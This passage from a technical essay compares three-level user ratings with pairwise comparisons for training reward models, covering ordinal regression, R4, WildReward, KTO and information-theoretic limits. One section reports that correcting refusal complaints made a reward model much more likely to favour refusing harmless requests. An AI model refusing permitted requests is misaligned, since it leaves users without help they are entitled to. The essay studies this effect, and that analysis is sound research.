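| Imitate only the positive examples | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| REINFORCE with fixed rewards | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| KTO, a method for answers marked good or bad | 46.9% | 66.1% |

The third level made no clear difference except with KTO, where the two-level version deteriorated and began producing invalid commands. Each figure comes from about 330 games, so the 4.7-point gap in the first row could be chance. Chen, Gul and colleagues suggest that the neutral label made the training data cleaner but reduced the amount, because the model labelled many positive replies "neutral" and training then ignored them.

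The study didn't directly test "partially correct". "Neutral" meant a reply didn't clearly express approval or disapproval, and earned a reward of 0, while "partially correct" is a judgement of the answer and earned half the full reward. The study also had no pairwise condition.

The results raise doubts about the value of penalties. The versions that learned only from positive examples did best, and Chen, Gul and colleagues think the negative examples confused the model. But penalties consistently helped a little in the earlier simulation, and Kojima and colleagues found that a system trained only on positive examples did slightly worse than one that also used negative examples. A developer would have to test whether penalties help their own system.

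Choi, another of the 2023 study's authors, has also moved towards feedback that users give without being asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi look for it in what people type to chatbots. This feedback is a noisy signal to learn from, as they note in the paper's subtitle.

Some of that apparent noise may come from how researchers measure improvement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had models revise their answers with and without seeing the user's complaint. The revisions written with the complaint fixed the problem more often, but in most settings a language model comparing the two versions preferred the one written without it. In a pairwise comparison, a judge other than the user can therefore prefer the answer that does less of what the user asked for.

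## Learning a reward model from graded feedback

Gao and colleagues chose to make a partially correct passage worth half as much as a correct one. A developer can instead train a reward model on the labels and learn the thresholds between them from the data, which requires assuming only the order of the labels.

### One prediction per threshold

Ordinal regression assumes that each answer has a hidden quality score. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a version that adds random noise to this score and chooses the label by which thresholds the total passes. Three labels need two thresholds, one on each side of "partially correct". Because all the labels depend on one score, a rating of "correct" also makes "partially correct" more likely relative to "wrong".

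A reward model can learn this by answering one yes-or-no question per threshold. Suppose it reads the question about St Albans and the answer "Alban", and predicts a 0.9 chance that the user's label will be higher than "wrong" and a 0.6 chance that it will be higher than "partially correct". If the labels are numbered 1 to 3, the answer's score is

1 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5

The two predictions imply a 10 percent chance of "wrong", 30 percent of "partially correct" and 60 percent of "correct", so 2.5 is also the model's predicted average label number.

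The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the right reply to each question:

| User's label | Higher than "wrong"? | Higher than "partially correct"? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes (0.9) | Yes (0.6) | 0.62 |
| Partially correct | Yes (0.9) | No (0.4) | 1.02 |
| Wrong | No (0.1) | No (0.4) | 3.22 |

An ordinary classifier treats the three labels as unrelated categories, and its loss depends only on the probability it gave to the label the user chose. If the user pressed "wrong", the loss is the same however the remaining probability is split between "partially correct" and "correct". With the loss used here, moving probability from "correct" to "partially correct" reduces the loss, because the second prediction improves.

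If both predictions come from one hidden score through the logistic function, the score for "Alban" is 2.2 above the first threshold and 0.4 above the second, so the thresholds are 1.8 apart. Training learns this distance along with the scores, and would move the thresholds closer together if users rarely pressed "partially correct". Afsharrad and colleagues learn thresholds in the same way, but apply them to the difference between two answers' rewards.

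However, adding up the predictions makes the labels equally spaced again. An answer that is certain to be partially correct scores 2, and so does one that is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 imply the same trade-off, so the sum sets the value of "partially correct" much as Gao and colleagues did by hand. A developer could use the hidden score as the reward instead. Distances on that score come from the data, but they reflect how predictably people choose between labels, which may have little to do with how much more useful a correct answer is.

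Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, also use the expected label number as the reward. Their model learns separate weights for each label and ignores the labels' order until it calculates the expected number. They prove that the learner's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as it trains, if people choose labels the way the model assumes. They tested the method in small grid worlds with simulated ratings on four and six levels, so the results don't show whether real people's labels fit that assumption.

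### Boundaries that match the label shares

White and colleagues, who timed people rating and comparing robot clips, used a different loss. Their reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up, counting later moments slightly less. It then rescales the totals so that the lowest-scoring rated clip gets 0 and the highest-scoring gets 1. Boundaries divide this range into one interval per label. For a clip with total R, the probability of each label is proportional to

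e^(−k × (R − lower boundary) × (R − upper boundary))

The product of the two brackets is negative only when R lies between the boundaries, so the label for that interval gets the highest probability. The developer chooses k and sets it higher if people label consistently. Training adjusts the rewards to maximize the probability of the labels people gave.

The method sets the boundaries according to how often a person used each label. Suppose someone rates ten clips and calls three bad, five neutral and two good. The method sorts the clips by predicted total and puts the first boundary halfway between the third and fourth, and the second halfway between the eighth and ninth. The three lowest clips may not be the ones the person called bad, and the loss is meant to correct such errors. A stricter person who called six clips bad would get a higher first boundary. The method therefore adapts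 to one person's standards, but if a developer pooled many users' ratings, they would all share the same boundaries.

With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.8 and k at 30, a clip with a total of 0.5 has a 99 percent chance of being labeled "neutral". At 0.35, just above the first boundary, that chance falls to 77 percent, and "bad" has nearly all of the remaining 23 percent.

White and colleagues' tests don't settle how many labels are best. In their small Cheetah test, with one of the authors as the rater, three to seven labels worked better than two or eight. The researchers suggest that a person struggles to give each label a meaning when there are too many. Simulated ratings, with ten runs per setting, gave mixed results. A robot called Walker generally did better with more labels, and with five or six it beat one trained on comparisons. A robot called Quadruped beat one trained on comparisons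 when it had two or three labels, but got worse with more.

White and colleagues suspect that Quadruped's decline was caused by the simulated rater's label boundaries, which divided the range of possible rewards into equal intervals. The simulated rater also never made mistakes, so these tests don't capture the difficulty people have with long scales. Most of the evidence that a third label helps therefore comes from one expert and one robot.

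White and colleagues also warn that reward learning can suffer when some labels are much more common than others. This imbalance tends to grow as a policy improves, because most of its behaviour then deserves a high label, as happened in Gao and colleagues' system.

### Learning only the order

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that needs no boundaries. R4 picks one clip with each label at random, ranks the clips by predicted total reward and compares each clip's rank with its label. Suppose three clips have labels 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The first and third are each off by one, so the loss, which is the mean squared error, is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. R4 uses approximate ranks that change smoothly with the totals, because ordinary ranks jump between whole numbers and so provide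 no useful gradient for adjusting the rewards.

White and colleagues' loss pulls clips with the same middle label towards the middle of that label's interval, even if some are better than others. Kharyal and colleagues object that it does this for every label, but it does not do so for the highest and lowest. In the example above, a clip labelled "good" has an 89 percent chance of that label at a score of 0.9, the middle of the top interval, and a 99 percent chance at 1, so training keeps pushing its score up. Ordinal regression with a hidden score also pulls only clips with middle labels inwards. With three-level feedback, if users called both an answer that missed one detail and an answer that barely addressed the question "partially correct", training would move the two towards the same score.

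R4's loss is zero whenever every clip with a higher label has a higher total reward than every clip with a lower one. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the labels contain no mistakes, only such rewards minimise it. But the loss doesn't determine the value of the middle label. If "wrong" is worth 0 and "correct" 1, the loss is zero whether "partially correct" is worth 0.01 or 0.99. At 0.01, the policy would give up a certain half-right answer for a 2 percent chance of a correct one.

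Eight people tested the method by rating clips of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target (seven people) and a one-legged hopper (six). They chose how many levels to use, could add a lower one if they later saw something worse, and could replay or skip clips. Each person ended up with between 4 and 12 levels, and some used a level only once. Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person, then used those models to train the robots. On average, the arm scored −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with White and colleagues' loss, while the hopper scored 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White and colleagues' loss. Higher is better on both tasks, and both differences were statistically significant.

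Participants rated the workload at about 2 out of 7. The first three didn't receive that questionnaire, and nobody made pairwise comparisons, so the score doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing. Seven of the eight participants had a background in AI or computing, and all received guidance on what good and bad behaviour looked like. Their choice of four or more levels suggests that people who have set aside an hour to judge clips want finer distinctions than three labels allow, though a chatbot user in a hurry may not want them.

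R4 ranks every "partially correct" answer below every "correct" one, which could be wrong if a strict user gave the first label and a lenient user gave the second. The study also avoided this problem because each reward model learned from one person's feedback, but a chatbot developer would face it.

Simulations suggest that R4 handles imperfect labels better than White and colleagues' loss. In one task, R4 did about as well with 80 percent of the labels moved up or down a level as their loss did with 10 percent moved. In another, the number of levels made little difference to R4 but a large difference to their loss. Some of the variation in White and colleagues' tests may therefore come from their loss rather than the number of levels.

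### Labels inferred from conversations

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinal regression to chatbot conversations in which users gave no explicit ratings. The researchers took conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, and had the language model gpt-oss-120b infer from each user's next message how satisfied the user had been with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82 percent were neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. The researchers read 200 of these messages and found that most of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

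The labelling model used five levels for the training data, from worst to best: rejection ("You didn't answer my question"), pointing out an error ("I asked for Python, not C++"), neutral, interested engagement, and clear satisfaction ("Thanks, this solves it"). Peng and colleagues then dropped the neutral level, which left about 186,000 labels on four levels. None of the four means "partially correct", though pointing out an error comes closest.

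Positive labels were scarce, so the researchers also counted a neutral message as positive if it was within two turns of a positive one on a similar topic. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29 percent. Those figures imply that about a quarter of the labels were positive even before this step, whereas the first sample had 17 negative messages for every positive one. Much of the difference may come from the labelling prompt, which let the labelling model judge the answer itself when a message was unclear, marking a good answer as positive and a poor one as rejected. Some labels may therefore record the model's opinion of an answer instead of the user's.

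A developer could partly correct for this with a sample of labels from real users. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes an ordinal regression in which people and a language model have separate thresholds, and the model's scores can also depend on features of the answer that don't influence people in the same way.

### 572 complaints about refusals

Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even if it was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such cases among the negative labels and corrected about 572 of them, roughly 0.3 percent of the data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without the corrections and tested both versions on pairs of answers from the RM-Bench benchmark. The table shows how often each version chose the right answer.

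| Right choice | With corrections | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful request | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Answer a harmless request | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the first row, but the corrections also made the reward model much more likely to prefer refusing a harmless request. Refusals are presumably a small part of the data, so 572 labels could provide much of what the reward model learns about them. A developer who trains on users' ratings would need a similar check, because users will probably press "wrong" when the chatbot refuses their harmful requests.

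### How WildReward compares

Peng and colleagues trained two WildReward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with eight existing reward models trained mainly on pairwise comparisons. For each test, the table shows the scores of the larger WildReward model and ArmoRM, an existing model of similar size, along with the best score among the eight existing models.

| Test | WildReward | ArmoRM | Best rival |
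|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 71.5% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7% | 70.2% |

WildReward scored below seven of the eight other reward models on RewardBench but above all eight on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether attractive style or extra length sways a reward model's scores. It also scored slightly higher than the others on PPE's correctness test. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. That is plausible, but WildReward was also built on Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind the others, and trained on different conversations. To separate these causes, someone would have to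 train the same starting model on comparisons drawn from similar conversations.

Peng and colleagues also found that, among datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. This favours collecting a few labels from each of many users over collecting many labels from a few annotators.

WildReward was also better calibrated than ArmoRM, the only rival for which Peng and colleagues report a figure. When a well-calibrated model is 80 percent confident, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two answers' scores into a confidence, fitting the conversion on half of the normal RM-Bench pairs and testing it on the other half. The average error was 2.76 percent for WildReward and 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. A developer could use the confidence to send close cases to a person or a stronger model.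 When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the largest gaps, accuracy rose to 87 percent.

They also tested whether scores were comparable between prompts. For 948 answers to different prompts, they measured how often an answer with positive feedback scored higher than one with negative feedback. WildReward did much better than the other models. But gpt-oss-120b labelled these conversations by nearly the same procedure as the training data, and only WildReward had learned to predict such labels. Two authors checked the labels and removed complaints that they thought reflected personal taste, so the test excludes some of the disagreement that a developer would meet in practice.

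*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) found a similar gain in calibration from three labels. Its reward model predicts a score from 1 to 9 and learns from comparisons. The researchers then labelled the answers and trained the model to score bad ones 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. The calibration error of the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 10.62 to 5.18 percent. Results on four benchmarks were mixed, with the overall average slightly lower for three of the four model sizes. The researchers blame noise in the labels, most of which an AI system had assigned with only simple manual correction. This method also sets the distances between labels by hand, since each label covers three points.

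### Training a chatbot with WildReward

Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and WildReward scored them. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. They repeated this with ArmoRM in place of WildReward.

| Test | Before training | With ArmoRM | With WildReward |
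|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro, general knowledge | 48.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

WildReward gave the better result on every test except MMLU Pro. The largest gains were on the two sets of open-ended requests, where another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the answers. When Peng and colleagues instead sampled four answers per prompt before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. They suspect that as the model changed during training, these answers soon stopped resembling what it would write.

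The experiment shows that labels inferred from conversations can train a useful reward model. However, DPO requires only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, so it made no use of scores that are comparable between prompts. Peng and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on the scores because it takes a lot of compute and is hard to keep stable.

### Reducing graded labels to good and bad

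Some training methods accept only two labels. The best known is KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), designed for simple signals of approval or disapproval. Like DPO, it trains the policy without a separate reward model. An answer's reward is the logarithm of how much more probable training has made it. KTO compares this reward with a reference point, which estimates how far the policy has moved overall, and pushes good answers above it and bad answers below it. The push fades for answers far from the reference point in either direction, so an answer marked good has little effect on training if the policy now gives it a very low probability. This helps if the label was a mistake, but it can also prevent the policy from learning from difficult examples.

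For ratings with more than two levels, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating those above a threshold as good and those below it as bad, and giving extreme ratings more weight. A developer with three labels must then decide how to treat the middle one. Ethayarajh and colleagues also recommend weighting the examples so that the total weight of the good ones is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. The table applies this rule to the labels from the end of Gao and colleagues' study, with a weight of 1 for each good label.

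| "Partially correct" becomes | Good and bad labels | Weight of each bad label |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 84% and 16% | 3.5 to 5.2 |
| Bad | 69% and 31% | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Discarded | 81% and 19% | 2.9 to 4.3 |

If "partially correct" counts as good, "Alban" gets the same label as a full explanation of the name, so training doesn't favor the explanation. If it counts as bad, "Alban" gets the same label as the wrong answer, "Bede". A developer could count it as good at half the weight, but that weight would be another value set by hand.

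Discarding the middle label makes sense if it mostly marks unclear cases. In Chen, Gul and colleagues' game with abstract shapes, KTO did much better when the model could label unclear replies "neutral" and leave them out. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) discards far more, using scores from three automatic evaluators. It keeps an answer as good only if all three scores are at least 7, or as bad only if all are at most 4, and the scores must also be close together. Only 3.45 percent of the answers pass. The good ones average 9.23 and the bad ones 2.42, but KTO uses only the two labels, so it treats an answer scored 7 the same as one scored 10.

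Because users seldom reply, few developers would have enough labels left after discarding so many. A user may also be quite sure that an answer is half right, so "partially correct" does not mean the same as "unclear".

Two labels can be enough to train a good model. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO on one answer per prompt, 72 percent less data than DPO used. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the DPO model, a difference within the margin of error. However, they made the labels from pairwise comparisons by marking the chosen answer good and the rejected one bad, so the experiment doesn't show how much merging three grades into two harms training. They left the design of a loss function for graded scores to later work.

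One possible design extends Binary Classifier Optimization, which *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes alongside KTO. This method uses the policy's implied reward to predict whether the user will press thumbs up or thumbs down, which amounts to ordinal regression with a single threshold. With a second threshold, the same loss could train a policy on "wrong", "partially correct" and "correct" without merging labels. But the reward's prompt-dependent term, which cancels when DPO compares two answers, remains when a single answer is rated, so thresholds that suit one question may not suit another.

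## What each kind of feedback can and cannot tell the learner

A reward model can't learn more about users' judgements than their feedback contains, whatever loss a developer trains it with. Information theory measures this content in bits. A choice between two answers contains at most 1 bit, the amount in a yes-or-no reply when both replies are equally likely. A choice among three labels contains at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

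### Bits in a label and in a choice

A label reaches 1.58 bits only if users press all three buttons equally often. In general, the average content is the entropy, which adds up each label's share times log₂(1/share). For the shares of "correct", "partially correct" and "wrong" in the first round of Gao and colleagues' study, that gives

0.477 × 1.07 + 0.115 × 3.12 + 0.408 × 1.29 = 1.40 bits

By the ninth round, "correct" had become much more common and the entropy of a rating had fallen to 1.20 bits. A press of "correct" carried only 0.53 bits because it was easier to predict, while a press of "wrong" carried 2.64. The entropy of a comparison stays at about one bit as the model improves, because each side of the screen still wins about half the time if the developer randomises the positions. But when the two answers are equally good, the user's choice is random and the whole bit is noise.

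Mistakes lower both figures. Suppose that 18 percent of replies are wrong, the rate Gao and colleagues estimated for their labels. Assume also that each possible reply is correct equally often, and that a mistaken label is equally likely to be either of the other two. Mistakes then add 0.86 bits of noise to a label and 0.68 to a comparison, leaving 0.72 bits of information about the right label and 0.32 about the better answer.

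On these assumptions, a label contains more information than two comparisons, but the assumptions overstate what a label contains. With the shares that Gao and colleagues observed, the same subtraction leaves 0.54 bits in round one and 0.33 in round nine, about the same as a comparison. A comparison contains 0.67 bits at an error rate of 6 percent, the rate when Shah and colleagues had people compare circles, but only 0.03 bits at 40 percent, the rate for spelling mistakes. How hard the two answers are to tell apart can therefore affect the amount of information much more than the number of response options does.

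In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) used data in which people had rated the same films twice to estimate how much real ratings reveal about taste, without knowing the correct ratings. If only a person's taste connects the two ratings, the information that one gives about the other is a lower limit on what a single rating reveals about taste. They measured 0.423 bits per rating on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. The ten-point scale could in principle hold 3.32 bits, so people evidently could not use the extra points consistently. A three-level scale would presumably fall between 0.423 and 0.825 bits.

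Kluver and colleagues then divided the information in a rating by the time it takes to give, using Sparling and Sen's measurements. A two-point scale gave 0.108 bits per second and a ten-point scale gave 0.188, so the ten-point scale was more efficient even though it was slower. They did not measure pairwise comparisons. The figures cover only people who rate, and a finer scale could put some of them off. The method also overestimates the information if people remember their first rating and repeat it. Kluver and colleagues recommended an experiment that would randomly assign people to different scales and have them rate the same films again later, but nobody had run it at the time.

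### Labels that tie

Labels can't rank two answers that received the same label. If two answers are rated independently, the chance of such a tie is the sum of the squares of each label's share of the ratings. In Gao and colleagues' study, that chance was 41 percent in round one and 53 percent in round nine. Two "correct" answers would have accounted for 56 percent of the ties in round one and 91 percent in round nine.

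Ties become more common as the model improves. If 90 percent of answers were "correct" and the other two labels had 5 percent each, about 82 percent of pairs would tie. Two answers to the same question would tie even more often, because an easy question tends to get two correct answers. Three-level ratings therefore become less useful for ranking good answers, and a developer with a strong model might learn more from a fourth label above "correct" than from the middle one.

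Users can still choose between two correct answers, which is the best argument for comparisons late in training. But by then the answers may be so close that users choose inconsistently, and the developer would need many votes to learn which is better.

### Two bad answers

A comparison shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. Suppose a user asks for a tax deadline and both answers give the wrong date, but one is more polite. Most users may pick the polite one, and their votes wouldn't show that both answers are bad. With three-level feedback, users who knew the date would press "wrong" for both.

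For much of training, this makes no difference. Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the best policy, because the policy has to produce some answer and receives the extra amount whichever one it produces.

The zero point matters when a developer compares rewards with a fixed cut-off, for example to keep only good answers for further training, or to decide when the system should decline a question or pass it to a person. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, a cut-off of 0 could accept both wrong deadlines and reject two excellent answers to another prompt. Graded labels give the rewards a fixed reference point, and WildReward's scores, which came from such labels, were more comparable between prompts than those of competing reward models. Comparisons can teach a system when to decline only if "I don't know" is sometimes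 one of the two answers.

The position of zero on the reward scale also affects methods that train on a single answer to each prompt. Gao and colleagues gave "partially correct" a reward of 0.5, which made the half-right answer "Alban" more likely. If they had subtracted 0.5 from all three rewards for a passage, that label would have had no effect on "Alban", even though the differences between the rewards would have been the same.

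*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) sets the zero point of the reward scale by adding an option to reject both answers, much like Arena's "both are bad" button. Rejection has a reward of 0, and the chance of choosing each option is proportional to e^reward. The table shows two pairs of answers with the same difference in reward.

| Rewards | Pick the first | Pick the second | Reject both |
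|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| −1.1 and −2.2 | 23% | 8% | 69% |

In both rows, three quarters of the people who pick an answer pick the first, so only the rejections of both answers distinguish a decent pair from a poor one. Some annotators can already reject both. Annotators for the dataset HelpSteer2-Preference could choose "Neither response is valid", but according to Rho and Lee those examples were removed before training.

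Rho and Lee warn developers not to discard rejections to balance the data. Dropping half of them would raise every reward by log 2, or 0.69, and some bad answers would then score above zero. The same error would occur if users who disliked both answers replied half as often as everyone else. Three-level labels have the same weakness, since the share of "wrong" labels depends on which users press the button.

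Rho and Lee tested their reward model on a small language model that continues film reviews. A sentiment classifier made the choices in place of people. Systems often generate several answers and show the one with the highest predicted reward. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, average quality improved, but the number of bad outputs that the reward model scored as acceptable rose from 104 to 210. When nearly all the candidates are bad, adding more makes it more likely that one will get a high score by mistake. Rho and Lee then generated the candidates in two batches of 16 and required a higher score before accepting one. This reduced the number of bad outputs scored as acceptable to 63, with little loss of average quality.

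The simulated choices used the same sentiment score as the cutoff between good and bad for every prompt. Real users apply different standards to different questions, and they differ from one another on the same question.

### Which improvement matters more

Comparisons also don't show how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. Training can't always produce both improvements, because a model's capacity is limited and a penalty keeps it close to the starting model. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

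In the main example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has better spelling and style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is far better if the developer values the medical correction at 100 and each of the other improvements at 0.2.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the developer's preferred model from only the direction of each comparison. Suppose that only two models are possible, and that the first is better on one prompt and the second on another. Two developers agree on both comparisons but prefer different models, because one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their data are identical, so any method will give them the same model, and one of them will get the model they didn't prefer.

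The proof works only if training cannot produce a third model that gives the better answer to both prompts. If it could, both developers would want that model, and comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that the developer has consistent preferences between whole models, which amounts to giving every answer to every prompt a value and adding up these values, weighted by the answers' probabilities. The theorem shows only that no method using comparisons *always* succeeds. Such a method could still choose well most of the time.

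Under the Bradley-Terry model, many votes together indicate how much better one answer is than another, as well as which is better. If 95 percent of people prefer answer A to B and 55 percent prefer C to D, the gap between A and B is presumably larger. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two improvements would look equally large. They also note that most datasets contain only one vote per pair, although a reward model can partly compensate by pooling votes on similar pairs.

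I find the first objection convincing, but a third one is weaker.

Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much each improvement was worth to them and found that the amounts did not follow a logistic curve. But the Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve only for the noise in judgements of a single pair, not for how the difference in value varies from pair to pair.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, point out that votes also cannot show what scale the values of answers are on. One can write the Bradley-Terry model so that the chance of choosing A is u_A / (u_A + u_B), where u is the value of an answer. This predicts the same votes as the usual formula if the reward is the logarithm of u. When three quarters of people choose A, its value may therefore be 1.1 points higher than B's or three times as high, and no number of votes can show which.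 If the second reading is right, multiplying all the values for one prompt by ten changes no votes, so the votes give no information about how important the prompt is. Zhao and colleagues prove that the trained model can then fall short of the best one by a factor that grows with the number of strategies it can choose from.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators to choose the better of two answers and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Five annotators, some students and some experienced freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs this way. Some replies used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. One annotator gave 6.34 for a proper list of data structures over an answer that was only "#NAME?". Another pair, two acceptable definitions of "nuclear family", got 0.13.

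The annotators reported that stating an amount added roughly 6 to 10 percent to the time each pair took. They never had to pay, and on a small shared set their replies agreed only about 67 percent of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum train on the amounts by replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with the squared difference between the reward gap and the stated amount. An improvement worth $5 should then produce five times the gap of one worth $1. They prove that minimizing this loss finds the best model if the data cover every pair of answers and each extra dollar is worth the same to the person. Their version of DPO with this loss is called CDPO.

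Whitfill and Slocum first compared CDPO with DPO on pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could judge which model they preferred overall. CDPO favoured the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3 percent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, and CDPO was right in 44 of them and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both methods were counted as right when the annotator had no preference. This is direct evidence that the amounts help, but Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which makes a favourable result more likely.

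A second experiment used a reward model in place of people. CDPO used the exact difference in reward between two answers, while DPO used only which answer was better. CDPO's answers received a 50 percent higher average reward than DPO's. This indicates how much knowing the strength of a preference would help if people could state it without error.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the annotators' real replies. The first five rows show how often each method ranked the preferred answer first on new pairs.

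| | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since CDPO loses some accuracy on style and gains some on substance. But both methods ranked barely more than half of the pairs correctly, about as many as guessing would. The results also varied widely with β, the strength of the penalty. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly and DPO 50 percent, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34 percent correctly. CDPO never did worse than DPO on these measures, but Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for them. The two methods scored almost the same on general knowledge tests.

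Asking ordinary users to state amounts of money would be awkward, because they might suspect that a price rise was coming. Richer users would also tend to state larger amounts. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, but this requires many answers from the same person, and most users give few.

A developer could instead look for signs of how strong a preference is that require no extra effort from users. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, 2025) treats quick choices and agreement between annotators as rough signs of a strong preference, and uses them only to rank comparisons against similar ones. Its experiments used simulated response times. Even with real response times, a quick choice may show only that a difference is obvious, like a spelling mistake, not that it matters.

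### Whether three labels escape the problem

Three-level labels solve part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues describe a model that can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The values in this table are invented to fit their example.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
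| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total but is not the best on any prompt. It loses to A on two of the three prompts, so standard training on comparisons would choose A. If users press "correct" for anything worth 0.9 or more and "wrong" for 0, C gets three "correct" labels and A gets only two. These labels favor C, the best strategy, because they don't record the small margins by which A beats it.

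Zhao and colleagues think careful reasoning is often in C's position. A model that backtracks to check its work makes fewer mistakes overall, but on an easy question the checking looks unnecessary. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of an annotator and had it choose between two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. Users giving three-level feedback could mark both answers "correct", so training would not discourage the checking.

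In Whitfill and Slocum's medical example, labels would probably also favour the right model. If users noticed the dangerous advice, fixing it would change the label from "wrong" to "correct", while fixing the spelling in other answers would leave their labels at "correct".

But the impossibility proof still holds when labels replace comparisons. Suppose one model gets a medicine dose right and a trivia question wrong, and another does the reverse. Each receives one "correct" and one "wrong", whichever question the developer cares about more. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that 1 out of 5 on a rating scale isn't one fifth as good as 5 out of 5. Setting or learning the distance between labels would fix that, but the dose still wouldn't count for more than the trivia question. Labels for the strength of a preference, such as those Afsharrad and colleagues model, have the same limit, because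 an answer can be "significantly better" on an unimportant question.

The developer can supply the missing weights instead of users, because the preferences in the theorem are the developer's own. A developer who thinks medical questions matter ten times as much as quizzes can give labels or comparisons on medical questions ten times the weight. This is crude, since it also treats a typing error in a medical answer as important, but it doesn't require asking users an extra question.

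A developer can also add a few absolute judgements to a large set of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the number of such judgements only has to grow with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies to keep the shortfall within a fixed factor. They suggest that flags on especially poor answers could provide these judgements, and a developer could collect such flags with a "wrong" button beside the comparison. However, the voting result assumes exact values, and a flag is much less precise.

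### Choosing by measured noise

If a developer only needs to know how good some answers are relative to each other, the choice between formats depends on how accurately each one estimates this. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem for scores and comparisons. People give n replies about d answers, spread evenly. A score is the answer's quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ_c. In a comparison, people pick the answer that seems better after noise with a standard deviation of σ_o has been added to the difference. This is the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve where Bradley-Terry uses a logistic one. For the best possible method in the worst case, the average squared error per answer is:

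- scores: σ_c² × d/n
- comparisons: between 0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

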